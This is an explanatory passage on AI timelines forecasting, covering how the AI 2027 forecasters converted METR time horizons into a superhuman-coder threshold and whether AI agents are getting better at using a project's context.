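Lifland and Jurkovic prepared their forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project. Lifland thinks an AI could replace the best programmers once it can reliably do real work that takes the best people six months under strong incentives. He raises this to ten years for METR's tasks and baseliners. The forecast counts 2,000 working hours in a year, so he converts 1,000 hours of the best people's work into 20,000 hours on METR's scale, a factor of 20.

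This is slightly more than the largest gap METR found between its contractors and maintainers, but Lifland's factor also allows for METR's baseliners being less skilled than the best engineers and not always experts in the subject, and for real work having less feedback than METR's tasks. In the other direction, he allows for the unrealistically strict scoring of some METR tasks. He cites the 5- to 18-fold gap but expects familiarity with the code to matter less on long tasks, because a newcomer has time to learn it.

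Lifland is very uncertain about both figures. His 80% intervals run from one week to 12 years for the best people's time, and from one month to 1,200 years on METR's scale. The time on METR's scale is about 4 times as long at the lower end and 100 times as long at the upper end. Jurkovic doesn't make this conversion, and puts the required horizon at about six weeks of work, partly because METR's own baseliners had a measured horizon of only 90 minutes.

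A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, which would delay the result by about a year and a half if growth held steady at the forecast's 4.5-month doubling time.

The AI Futures Project kept METR's horizon in its next model but was no surer what length to require. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, asks whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or it would have to be 100 years. The longer horizon is about 1,200 times the shorter, so even a 20-fold correction is small by comparison. Kokotajlo also suspects that METR used more skilled people for its longer tasks, but guesses that this makes little difference in practice.

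Forecasts depend even more on how horizon growth will change than on whose hours the forecasters use. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a researcher objects that the project's model is far too sensitive to the horizon. Changing the assumption about whether each doubling is easier than the last can move the predicted date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

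Kokotajlo would prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work, if good data existed. Researchers could then measure the effect on the employees themselves, without having to convert contractors' hours. By mid-2026 the project was giving its own estimates of this speed-up more weight than horizons. But the speed-up is hard to measure, as METR's second trial shows.

### Is AI catching up on context?

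AI models used to make poor use of information available to them. In one of METR's original tests, agents had to work with an unfamiliar programming interface and could read a guide to it in a local file. Kwa and colleagues report that even successful agents typically first guessed how the interface worked and read the guide only after an error.

Newer agents can search large codebases and keep notes in files as they work. Kokotajlo thinks it's plausible that very large collections of such files, along with regular retraining, could make up for AI's limited ability to learn continually from experience. If so, an AI could gradually get to know a project as an employee does.

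The strongest evidence that agents can keep track of a large project comes from Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. It estimates that in March 2026 the best public models had a 50% horizon of between one month and several years on certain software tasks whose results are easy to check. The estimate assumes that the AI may spend about as much as a person would cost. At about the same time, METR measured a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Redwood's estimate is tentative, but it draws on demonstrations such as a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely on its own.

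An agent can't write a compiler without keeping many earlier design decisions consistent with each other, so the compiler is good evidence that agents can build up context on a project they start themselves. Taking over someone else's project is different, because the agent can test a compiler by running programs through it but can't test whether a company would prefer a quick patch to a thorough repair. Reading the whole codebase won't help if the answer is in an old email or was never written down.

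In METR's second trial, the returning developers went from a 19% slowdown with AI to an estimated 18% speed-up, which suggests that AI had become more useful to people who knew their projects well. The AI may have become better at using context, but better coding or the developers having more practice with the tools could also explain the change.

If missing context were still the main obstacle, we would expect AI to help more on small, new projects with little history. The new developers in the trial had more projects of this kind, yet their estimated speed-up was only 4%. This is weak evidence against missing context being the main obstacle, because the two groups' intervals overlap a great deal and the groups may have differed in other ways.

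The developers' reluctance to work without AI is also evidence that AI had become useful in their own projects. This evidence isn't decisive, because developers in the first trial badly misjudged AI's effect.

A better test would compare tasks that take contractors the same time but maintainers very different times. An AI that lacks context should do worse on a task that takes a contractor 90 minutes and a maintainer 5 than on one that takes them 90 and 80. As AI gets better at acquiring context, its success rate on the first task should eventually overtake its rate on the second, because the first takes little work for anyone who knows the project. Maintainers' times would then replace contractors' times as the predictor of which of these tasks the AI can do.
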